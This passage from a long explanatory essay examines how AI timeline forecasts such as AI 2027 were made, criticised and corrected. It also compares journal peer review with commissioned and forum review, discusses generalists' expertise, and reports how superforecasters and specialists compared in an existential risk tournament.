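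The website also displayed a graph of rising time horizons that people took for the timelines model's prediction. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, but the model used 10 per cent. The graph showed the latest AI system's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest systems, which would have made the fit look worse. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model hadn't produced the curve, which was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. By then Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted the results of new AI systems on versions of the graph and presented them as weak evidence for the forecast.

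The RE-Bench method had a similar problem. The write-up described fitting a curve to past scores, which predicted that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used a range of dates that each forecaster typed in, and Jurkovic's most likely date, in the second half of 2025, was earlier than the fitted range. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the typed-in ranges in a table in the write-up.

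titotal was on weaker ground in objecting that the authors had guessed the highest possible RE-Bench score. An unconstrained fit implied that AI had almost reached its ceiling, at about half the score of solutions that already existed. The authors were right to ignore it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

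### What did the authors concede?

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out, and the authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for superexponential growth because titotal had shown that, if anything, it counted against such growth. They also agreed that the graph didn't represent the model. In their first reply, they still called the forecast the best available.

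The AI Futures Project published a longer answer in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Corrections had moved Lifland's median in the trend model from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent. Fixing the bug accounted for nine of those 27 months. Most of the rest came from changes that another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested or inspired before titotal published anything. The largest of these, properly accounting for diminishing returns to research, added 13 months.

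The authors moved further from titotal on superexponential growth, saying they should have given it a probability above 45 per cent. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. To reach infinity with finite computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The argument is valid if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when growth becomes superexponential or how sharply it accelerates. That could happen after the horizon passes the ten years that Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

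The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone should publish a model like this. titotal said that people were making life decisions based on a "shoddy" toy model, and advised making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that people can't avoid making guesses about the future. They argued that someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on how long lawyers will have work, and that making a plan robust requires some idea of which futures are likely. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on the EA Forum, accepted many of titotal's technical points but still defended using imperfect models.

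That is a good defence of making a forecast, but it doesn't excuse presenting guesswork as data analysis. One commenter on the critique complained that the technical details were free parameters tuned to match the authors' intuitions. Lifland had tried not to do this but said he probably did to some extent. He had also hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer, in case newcomers decided the forecast was useless. The timelines page now has a disclaimer, dated December 2025, which says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". A forecast that followed Muehlhauser's guidelines would have had that sentence at the top from the start.

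### A new model with an old weakness

On the last day of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a replacement model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It still starts from METR's trend, but relates time horizons to effective compute rather than to calendar time. It simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI assistance will change the pace of progress. It treats "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, as a separate skill that AI must acquire after coding.

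The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research less in the meantime. The authors said these modelling changes affected their views more than all the new evidence about AI since April. Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and shortages of data. Kokotajlo felt full automation was less than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model.

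METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the replacement for some of the same reasons. The replacement has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. Changing only the parameter that controls whether doublings get easier could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. So the replacement corrected the arithmetic, but a forecaster's opinion about the shape of one curve could still determine the forecast date.

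By August 2026 the authors largely agreed. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation. They now give most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an AI able to replace the programmers would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

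log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This calculation gives a date around the spring of 2028. It is easy to follow, but the data are poor. Kokotajlo drew partly on a survey of Anthropic staff. Cunningham and colleagues used the same survey but thought its results were very likely exaggerated.

### How has the scenario held up?

In February 2026 the authors graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, but that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, they had predicted that coding agents would be impressive but unreliable, and that many companies would find uses for them anyway.

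The percentage depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, and counting every prediction equally would have given 75 per cent. Coding uplift scored badly, but the AI Futures Project told readers this was arguably unfair. The project had overestimated uplift at the scenario's starting point, before METR published a study with disappointing results, so a real improvement during 2025 only raised uplift to the level the scenario had assumed at the start.

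The August update put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The authors calculated that at 75 per cent, an AI that could replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. The higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up after February, because they had also dropped some older predictions and changed how they scored uplift. They thought the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the section on mid-2026 less so. China hadn't merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies weren't as secure as the story said. The authors' biggest error was about how much the public cared about AI, which a survey showed hadn't changed.

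The authors chose both the predictions and the scoring method, so the percentages are rough. But few forecasters make so many checkable claims or publish a list of their misses, and progress does seem to have been rapid, though somewhat slower than in the scenario.

### A faulty model and a reasonable forecast

A good grade for 2025 is weak evidence that the model was sound. In the table, both original curves start from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025, again without any speed-up from AI research.

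| Time since the start | Steady growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 5 working years |

After a year the difference is too small to measure reliably. The events of 2025 therefore tested whether AI would keep improving quickly, which many other forecasters also expected, but not the assumption that titotal attacked.

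titotal was right that the original model was unsound. It contained a serious bug, its results depended on a curve with little support, and readers couldn't easily tell which numbers came from data. The forecast is harder to judge. The story has its superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, which is still in the future, and Lifland's 80 per cent range in the method he preferred ran from 2025 to after 2050. Almost any outcome would fit a range that wide.

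In April 2025, Lifland's preferred model gave a median of December 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 because he suspected the model had problems he hadn't found. He later said he was glad he had. The corrections then moved the model's dates later too, which suggests he was right not to trust it too much, though this only compares his forecast with his own later estimates.

The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, so they aren't quite predictions of what will happen. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, revenue and uplift, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed.

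## Who checks these reports, and is that as good as peer review?

The critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model came out two months after the scenario. Academic journals try to catch mistakes before publication through peer review, in which independent specialists, usually anonymous, assess a paper and the editor relies on their assessments to decide whether to publish it. *AI 2027* and the reports by Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson were all published without peer review.

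The researchers asked colleagues and experts to comment on drafts of these reports. Open Philanthropy also used commissioned reviews, which are written assessments by outsiders whom the publisher chooses and often pays.

### How commissioned review worked

Open Philanthropy sent its reviewers a list of questions, including whether the report had any major issues to deal with before publication. Reviewers could ask for changes, but Open Philanthropy and the author decided whether to make them. Many of the reviews then went online.

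Some reviews came much later than the report. Carlsmith's draft was public in April 2021, and he posted the first set of reviews that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021). He added Lifland's review in October 2022, Levinstein's in July 2023 and the superforecasters' in October 2023.

A reader asked why the list of reviewers had so few mainstream machine learning researchers, and was told that their reactions hadn't been a priority. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how thoughtful people with different backgrounds would react. It approached some people because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith, in one direction or the other, and it told the Global Priorities Institute that reviews were welcome. This is a sensible way to find out how much people disagree, but a journal editor looking for technical mistakes would have started with specialists.

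Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for the superforecasters' review, or $11,000 for each of the 21 reviewers, although the contract also covered separate forecasts about AGI. Paying reviewers is "vanishingly rare" among journals, according to Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026).

### Thorstad's case for journals

David Thorstad, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued on his blog in June 2023 that effective altruists should rely much more on ordinary peer review. He compared the two systems point by point.

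He first argued that academic journals are more independent. Leading scholars run them and have no particular stake in a paper's conclusion. Effective altruists mostly publish on blogs, podcasts and forums devoted to their own causes, so readers can't be sure a piece appeared because its arguments were good.

Journal review also happens before publication, when it can still improve a paper or keep a bad one out, whereas forum comments come after people have read the piece. Authors sometimes ask for informal comments beforehand, but academics do that too, and then submit the paper for review.

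Journal reviewers usually have a doctorate in the subject and several good publications on it. Forum commenters often have neither, and Thorstad thought the reviewers foundations choose also lack these credentials, though to a lesser extent.

Journals normally hide reviewers' names from authors, and many also hide authors' names from reviewers. Open Philanthropy tended to tell authors who their reviewers were. Thorstad thought that a reviewer who wanted to stay on good terms with the author, and with the foundation paying for the review, would soften criticism and add praise. The temptation is greater if the review will be public and most of its readers are committed effective altruists.

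Thorstad's last objection was that commissioned reviewers have no power. A journal's reviewers can recommend rejection or demand revisions, often over several rounds, and the editor can enforce what they ask for. He believed that Open Philanthropy had in effect decided to publish before it received any reviews. He had never heard of it scrapping a report because of bad reviews, though he allowed that it might have done so occasionally.

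That observation is weaker than it sounds, because outsiders would seldom hear about a report that never appeared. A report that did appear is better evidence. In 2021 Davidson wrote one on "semi-informative priors", which estimated the chance of AGI mainly from how long and how hard people had been trying to build it. Open Philanthropy got three reviews:

- Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, wasn't comfortable with expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability. Such a number can't distinguish a coin we know to be fair from a coin we know nothing about.
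- The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought the final figure of 7.3 per cent was much more precise than the vague question and arbitrary choices behind it allowed.
- The economist Robin Hanson trusted such a simple model more for medians than for low percentiles, which were the main thing Davidson had used it to estimate.

A critic on the EA Forum judged all three strongly negative, meaning that anyone who agreed with them wouldn't base decisions on the report the way Karnofsky had. Open Philanthropy published the report anyway. Karnofsky later wrote that his larger thesis, that this could be the most important century in history, seemed to have "survived all of this" and that he believed it more strongly than before.

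A journal would probably have demanded large changes or rejected the paper. But we know about these objections because Open Philanthropy published them, whereas a journal's referee reports usually stay private. Halpern also acknowledged that Davidson had partly addressed his concern by considering several versions of the model and weighting each.

The evidence on whether named reviewers soften their criticism is mixed. Dietrich Vollrath, one of the economists who reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, signed a review that put the chance of such growth at about zero. Thorstad gave the lowest estimate of any of Carlsmith's reviewers, although he was then working at the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. But two of Carlsmith's reviewers withheld their names, which suggests that some people worry about criticising in public.

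### How good is the evidence for peer review?

Thorstad cites a survey in which 93 per cent of researchers disagreed that peer review was unnecessary, and 89 per cent said it had improved their last published paper. This is some evidence in its favour, since these researchers also put up with its delays and rude referees. But academics owe their careers to the system, and they may not be the best judges of whether a revision made their own paper more accurate.

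He also cites two studies of how work fared after reviewers scored it. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) looked at research projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2005. Projects with better review scores produced more publications and citations. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) studied papers submitted to four leading economics journals and found that those the referees recommended more strongly later received more citations.

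Both studies suggest that reviewers can recognise work other researchers will find useful. The first is a fairly hard test because it compares only projects that were good enough to be funded. But some of the connection between reviews and citations may have other causes. The grant reviewers knew who the applicants were and may have favoured well-known scientists, whom people would have cited anyway. In economics, a paper with enthusiastic referees is more likely to appear in a top journal, which brings it more readers.

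The studies are much weaker evidence about whether peer review makes research more accurate, because people also cite papers that turn out to be wrong. Neither study compared journal review with any other kind, so they can't show that Benjamin Jones would have written a better review of Davidson's report if he had been anonymous.

However, when researchers resubmitted accepted papers to journals with only cosmetic changes, the papers didn't do particularly well. Acceptance is therefore partly luck, even if journals are reasonably good at choosing excellent papers overall.

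About ten anonymous members of the effective altruism movement had made a broader complaint in early 2023, in a long essay that Thorstad quoted. They thought the movement favoured unreviewed work, "often shallow-dive blogposts", by prominent people with little relevant expertise. These posts then appeared in bibliographies and reading lists as if they had settled the question, even when their authors had never meant them to. The group liked blog posts for starting discussions and letting more people join in, but wanted specialists from outside the movement to check important work, through peer review or something "genuinely equivalent".

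Carlsmith's report on the brain is too thoroughly documented to be called "shallow". The complaint about reading lists is harder to dismiss, because Cotra released her timelines report as a draft and people were still building on it years later.

### Would a journal have taken them?

Journals are slow. In a forum discussion of Bouchard (2026), *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, the mathematician Clara Torres Latorre said that she usually gets 60 to 90 days to review an article. The whole process takes at least six months and sometimes years. *AI 2027* replaced its timelines model within nine months of publication, so a journal might have been reviewing a forecast its authors no longer believed.

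Few journals want papers on these questions either. Some of the best evidence comes from Thorstad, who submitted a paper criticising the theorems about power-seeking AI to the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. The editor rejected it, complaining that the arguments it attacked ranged from "silly napkin-math" to speculative metaphysics, and worrying that even a critical paper might lend them legitimacy. Thorstad says leading journals most often reject his papers on effective altruism because referees or editors think the positions he criticises are too poor to deserve a reply.

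This is embarrassing for the generalists because it suggests that many specialists have a low opinion of their arguments. It is also awkward for anyone who wants journals to check those arguments, because the editor rejected a specialist's criticism for its subject, without claiming it contained a mistake.

A journal might also remove the part that a funder most wants. Thorstad leaves his personal probabilities out of academic papers because referees would object that his arguments didn't adequately support them and make him remove them. A peer-reviewed version of Carlsmith's report might have defended each premise more carefully and left out the 5 per cent estimate.

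Even so, some of this work can pass peer review. *AI Magazine*, a peer-reviewed journal, published an argument by the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Cohen thinks *Synthese* and the main AI conferences could find competent reviewers too. He says researchers should explore an unreviewed claim if it would matter a great deal, but people making decisions should generally wait until the claim has passed review. That is good advice for a government with plenty of time, but a funder that followed it in 2021 would have had very little peer-reviewed work on AI timelines to use.

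Gertler (2020), in *What are examples of EA work being reviewed by non-EA researchers?*, collected some other cases. One concerned functional decision theory, an account of rational choice that came out of Soares's institute. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on it and recommended major revisions. The paper had already been revised once and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz then published his report, which is unusual, to explain why the theory had trouble gaining ground among academic philosophers. *The Journal of Philosophy* did accept a related paper, which Soares wrote with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. This is only one example, but working with a specialist co-author is an obvious way for a generalist to meet a journal's standards.

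Carlsmith's CV lists a later chapter, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). Thorstad was one of the book's three editors. Editors often invite people to write for such books, so the chapter's publication is weaker evidence of quality than acceptance by a journal would be.

Referees miss things too. Torres Latorre spent 10 to 15 hours on her last review, which is a serious effort but probably not enough to check a simulation like the one behind *AI 2027* in detail. Even titotal, who went through the code, didn't recognise the bug as a bug.

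### Criticism after publication

Forum readers can catch errors quickly. Bouchard's post urging effective altruist organisations to pay outside experts for peer review originally recommended a service supposedly run by the academic publisher Wiley. Within about a day, Torres Latorre noticed that the company seemed to have nothing to do with Wiley, and Bouchard corrected the post.

But nobody assigns the work, so the difficult parts may go unchecked. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a forum post written to look for weaknesses in his forecasts, found them reasonable and broadly agreed with how he had interpreted the reports behind them. Its authors said they hadn't analysed the commissioned reviews of those reports, so they may have missed criticisms that were already published.

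The anonymous essay also objected to the EA Forum's voting system, in which established users can have 10 or even 16 times as much voting power as new ones, and low-scoring comments are hidden. It argued that this favoured accepted opinions. Its writers said they stayed anonymous because they feared losing funding. That is hard for an outsider to check, but if it is true, the fear would seriously limit what critics were willing to post.

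Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes to attract criticism through its AI Worldviews Contest, which Open Philanthropy (2023) described as the successor to a competition by the defunct FTX Future Fund. The contest sought essays on two questions: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were anonymous members of staff, whose own answers ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent on the first question and 5 to 50 per cent on the second. Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and the rest for clarifying the concepts.

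*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest received 135 entries. Two essays won $50,000 each. In one, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that interest rates show investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. If investors did, they would expect to be either much richer or dead, so they would have less reason to save and rates would be higher. In the other, Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no evidence that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outpace efforts to align it.

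Two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000 went to other sceptical essays. Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. He had earlier complained that AI safety researchers assumed the opposite without a rigorous argument.

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 in recognition of its 2022 tournament. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work.

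Readers asked what the contest had changed. Schukraft replied on the forum that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", and that a contest for challenges would naturally reward people who were less worried than the judges. Someone else asked which essays had changed a judge's estimate, and how. The announcement said only that the judges had often found some of an essay's arguments much more compelling than others, without identifying them. One commenter expected the opportunity to be wasted because of this omission.

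The winning essays presumably changed somebody's mind a little, since that was the main criterion. But the funder didn't say which arguments it had accepted, so outsiders had to guess. A journal tells even rejected authors what was wrong with their paper, and often makes authors fix the problems.

### Paying specialists to review in public

The Unjournal, a non-profit founded in 2023, tries to combine a journal's specialist reviewers with a forum's openness. It chooses research that might affect important decisions and pays experts to write public reports on it. They rate the work numerically and judge which tier of journal it deserves. The authors can respond, and the evaluators can then adjust their assessments. The Unjournal has completed more than 55 sets of evaluations.

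| | Journal | Open Philanthropy's reviews | EA Forum | The Unjournal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewers | Editors | The publisher of the report | Nobody | Its own managers |
| Specialists | Nearly always | Some | Occasionally | Nearly always |
| Reviewers' names | Hidden | Usually public | Public or pseudonymous | Reviewer decides |
| Text of the review | Usually private | Usually public | Public | Public |
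| Power to stop publication | Yes | No | No | No |

The Unjournal therefore meets most of Thorstad's conditions, but not the veto. Its *Open, reliable, and useful evaluation* argues for publishing the whole exchange. Readers can see how much the experts agree about the methods, and evaluators may explain themselves more fully when they know others will read their evaluations. Thorstad, however, expects publicity to make reviewers more timid. Letting each reviewer choose whether to be anonymous is a reasonable compromise.

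The Unjournal has evaluated work by Rethink Priorities, which employs generalists. It asked an economist with forecasting experience and a cell biologist to assess the organization's 2022 forecast for cultured meat. Each found specific problems, and their comments suggested that the forecast might have been too pessimistic. Using two reviewers from different disciplines is a practical answer to the objection that no single specialist can judge a report that crosses several fields.

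The evaluators can also influence authors, even though they have no veto. A paper on water treatment that no journal had published had helped persuade GiveWell to increase its grants for such programmes to more than $145 million. The Unjournal's experts found the paper useful but raised substantial problems with its statistics and cost estimates, and the authors adopted many of their suggestions in a new version.

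It has also evaluated work on the economics of AI. Reinstein (2023), *Evaluations of "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", and new hosting space*, announced reviews of the paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones that Davidson's critics and admirers both draw on. One of the two evaluators was Phil Trammell, who also reviewed Davidson. Few people know this subject well, so any system of review will keep relying on the same people.

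The cost of a paid review is modest. The Unjournal's *For prospective evaluators* lists pay of $200 to $400 per evaluation, including a bonus for finishing on time. Torres Latorre thought $300 to $500 plus tax would be fair for a review like her last one. At the $50 an hour that The Unjournal aims to pay, $400 covers eight hours, which isn't long for evaluating a report the size of Carlsmith's or Cotra's. Open Philanthropy could have paid for several hundred such evaluations with what it spent on the superforecasters.

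The organisations doing this research in 2026 can publish as soon as they think a piece is ready. Davidson posts articles on Forethought's website and Epoch AI releases reports on its own, so each organisation decides how much outside checking to seek. Bouchard thinks METR should have sought more outside checking for its work on time horizons, ideally at the proposal stage, when a mistake is easy to fix. Thorstad commented on Bouchard's post that the harder question is how an organisation responds to negative reviews.

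The Unjournal wants to evaluate at least one piece of research from every organisation in its area that effective altruists fund. It doesn't need permission to evaluate prominent authors' work, but it does ask junior authors. The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (April 2026) covers how to review AI research in time to matter, when reviewers are scarce and a piece may be relevant only briefly. One option it discusses is a faster, lighter process in which AI tools pick out a paper's claims and match them to the evidence. A commenter on Bouchard's post expected commercial review services to do worse than Claude Opus 4.7.

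## Do generalists know enough about the fields they cite?

If an author doesn't understand a subject, outside reviewers can only partly make up for it. Cotra relied on other people for much of the science in her timelines report. Carlsmith admitted that he wasn't an expert in the sciences he wrote about.

### Epistemic trespassing

The most careful version of this complaint comes from philosophy and isn't about AI. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they aren't. One example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace activism and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers' studies found no such effect, Pauling accused them of fraud. Success in one subject seems to encourage trespassing. In Plato's account, Socrates found that skilled Athenians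 thought their skill made them wise about the most important matters too.

Ballantyne thinks a less obvious kind of trespassing is much more common. Many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Hardly anyone is an expert in all of them, so nearly everyone who answers confidently is trespassing. When transformative AI will arrive is also a hybridized question. Cotra was trespassing when she wrote about it, but a professor of machine learning would have been too when estimating how much computation evolution had performed.

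Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who knows that she lacks either should become less confident, unless she has a good defence. She might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most of us would say of astrology, but outsiders are bad at judging which fields are worthless. She could also argue that her own field's evidence settles the question, but then she has to explain why it is still disputed.

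Generalists are more likely to say that their skills carry over. Psychologists have studied this for a century, and Ballantyne finds their results discouraging. In one experiment, schoolboys shot at a target under water. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, but that was a small change to the task. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure.

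A study of historians is closer to the generalist's situation. Samuel Wineburg gave professional historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the first battle of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but the historians as a group beat the students because they knew to ask who had written each document and why. Carlsmith probably had a similar advantage when he wrote about the brain. He could notice that people meant different things by the brain's computing power, but he was less able to judge whether neuroscientists had good reasons for neglecting electrical synapses.

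Ballantyne also cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject tend not to notice how little they know, because recognising a good answer takes the same knowledge as giving one. If this applies to generalists, their caveats will leave out the weaknesses they don't know enough to notice.

His argument counts against confident answers more than against research. He accepts that people may look into questions beyond their competence, and suspects that we must trespass to answer most important questions. He also allows experts to make conditional claims, such as "if the other field is right about this, then that follows". We can read much of Cotra's report this way, since readers can put their own figure for the brain's computing power into her model. But her overall forecast gave little probability to transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now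 expect, even though her distribution looked wide.

Ballantyne's remedy is to work with people from the other field. If a colleague who knows the evidence thinks your answer sounds right, you have more reason to believe it. Carlsmith's interviews are an example. Ballantyne concedes that an outsider may not know whether those colleagues are representative of their field, and Carlsmith had the same worry about his interviewees.

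Levy and Varley are more sympathetic to trespassers in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. This is hard in several fields at once, because it takes some knowledge of neuroscience, for example, to tell which neuroscientists to trust.

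Noahpinion's blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* treats Ballantyne's essay as a long argument that people should stay in their lane, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That reading is unfair to Ballantyne, but the question is a good one here, because machine learning researchers have no stronger claim than economists to expertise on the whole question of when AI will transform the economy.

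Other philosophers think trespassing is wrong mainly because experts use authority earned in one subject to persuade novices in another. Carlsmith and Cotra hardly did this, since neither was famous and Carlsmith disclaimed expertise. However, readers may have trusted their reports more because a foundation with billions of dollars had published them.

### Why not hire a specialist?

An EA Forum contributor made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy. In 2021 the organisation had commissioned David Humbird to study whether cultured meat, grown from animal cells, could ever become cheap enough to replace a substantial share of the meat people eat. Humbird had a doctorate in chemical engineering and long experience of estimating the costs of industrial processes. The contributor asked why Open Philanthropy hadn't chosen people with comparable expertise in AI to write its AI reports. Cotra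 did have Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei as advisers, but the contributor thought that advisers usually have limited input and that an expert should have been the first author.

The post was an unfinished draft, and its writer admitted knowing very little about the technical side of AI. Several readers wrote replies that were more detailed than the post.

One reader asked who would have done a better job than Cotra, and the writer suggested some of the most cited AI researchers. Another reader pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, one of those researchers, typically declined to make predictions about AI risk more than five years ahead. That would have made him an odd choice for a forecast that ran to 2100.

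Readers also argued that building AI systems and forecasting them are different skills. A researcher may have excellent intuitions about which network will best tell traffic lights from dogs, but these may not help much to forecast AI in 2042. One commenter couldn't think of anyone who could have predicted even roughly what GPT-3 would be able to do. Climate scientists routinely make long-range projections, but most AI researchers don't.

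This is a good reply to the comparison with Humbird. He had to work out what a process would cost at a larger scale, which chemical engineers do for a living. In 2020 hardly anyone was employed to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, apart from a few people with jobs like Cotra's.

Carlsmith's defenders said that his report on power-seeking AI made few technical claims. Other people, some of them highly technical, had already put forward most of the arguments, and he turned their fuzzy intuitions into premises that readers could accept or reject one at a time. Philosophers are trained to do this, and one commenter expected the average philosopher with strong quantitative skills to do it better than the average economist or AI researcher. The reviewers' exchanges with Carlsmith support the defence, since the reviewers could usually say which premise they disagreed with. But a philosopher's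 training helps less with the probabilities, some of which depend largely on how machine learning works. The defence also doesn't apply to his report on the brain, which is full of technical claims.

Another commenter argued, more self-servingly, that specialists who badly wanted to understand humanity's future would already be taking part in effective altruist discussions, so their absence suggests that they aren't interested. The argument has some merit, because people who don't care about a question often answer it carelessly. But specialists who had looked at the arguments and found them weak would also stay away. If effective altruists assume that absent specialists aren't interested, they won't learn what those specialists objected to.

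Another suggestion was to have a specialist lead a team, as in the Stern Review. In July 2005 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, asked the economist Nicholas Stern to lead a review of the economics of climate change. Treasury economists prepared it with independent academics as consultants, and experts from the Walker Institute reviewed the science. Open Philanthropy could have afforded a similar review, but one commenter doubted that it could get very experienced experts at short notice.

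Someone would also have had to decide who should lead a Stern-style review of AI timelines. Stern's team wanted an economist's answer and could start from projections that climate scientists had already made. No such projections existed for AI, and an economist would probably have organised the review very differently from a neuroscientist. The economists' 2026 paper on whether AI can speed up its own development comes fairly close to the Stern model and suggests that the model can work well, but it came out five years after Davidson's report on growth and drew on his later work.

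The mistakes critics have found so far don't settle whether generalists know enough about the fields they cite. Cotra's largest error was about algorithmic progress, which is close to her own subject, and the worst fault in the AI 2027 timelines model was a coding error, so neither looks like a typical outsider's mistake. But both were relatively easy to find, because anyone can compare a growth rate with later data or rerun a program. If Carlsmith misjudged how much computation a synapse needs, it may be decades before anyone can show it.

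### Did superforecasters beat the experts?

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because people with different backgrounds can answer the same questions and have their answers checked against what happens. Superforecasters are the obvious generalists to test. Their reputation rests partly on a claim that they beat American intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30 per cent.

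technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, looked for every study that might support such claims. Arb is a research consultancy, and Open Philanthropy funded the work. They found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with experts, and the famous figure turned out to be misleading. It came from setting the intelligence analysts' prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts, against the most accurate of many statistical methods for combining other people's forecasts. That method gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. When the forecasters used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of their forecasts did notably worse.

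The winning side included thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, and the review was corrected after a reader pointed this out. Good Judgment's *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* says that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The analysts also may not have been forecasting within their specialties. One commenter noted that an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been predicting the price of the rouble.

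In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3 per cent better. With 40 per cent confidence, technicalities and colleagues suspected that expertise might matter more in a complex field such as machine learning. They suggested recruiting machine learning researchers who were excited about forecasting.

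A later version of their work, the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, says that generalist forecasters can outperform experts, but that nobody knows by how much or in which subjects.

### A tournament about human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested the two groups on AI. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win money for persuading others.

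The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts for that year, so it asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who came closest. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, superforecasters did better at this than specialists. But that was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

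The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and Hadshar gives those for AI:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

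The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. They also found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome soon.

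Some participants gave more ordinary explanations. One recalled that everyone else on the team went by a mostly anonymous username, that many notes seemed hastily written, and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then, this participant had forgotten the details of the question. Another kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements.

Part of the disagreement was about when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that AGI would exist by 2070:

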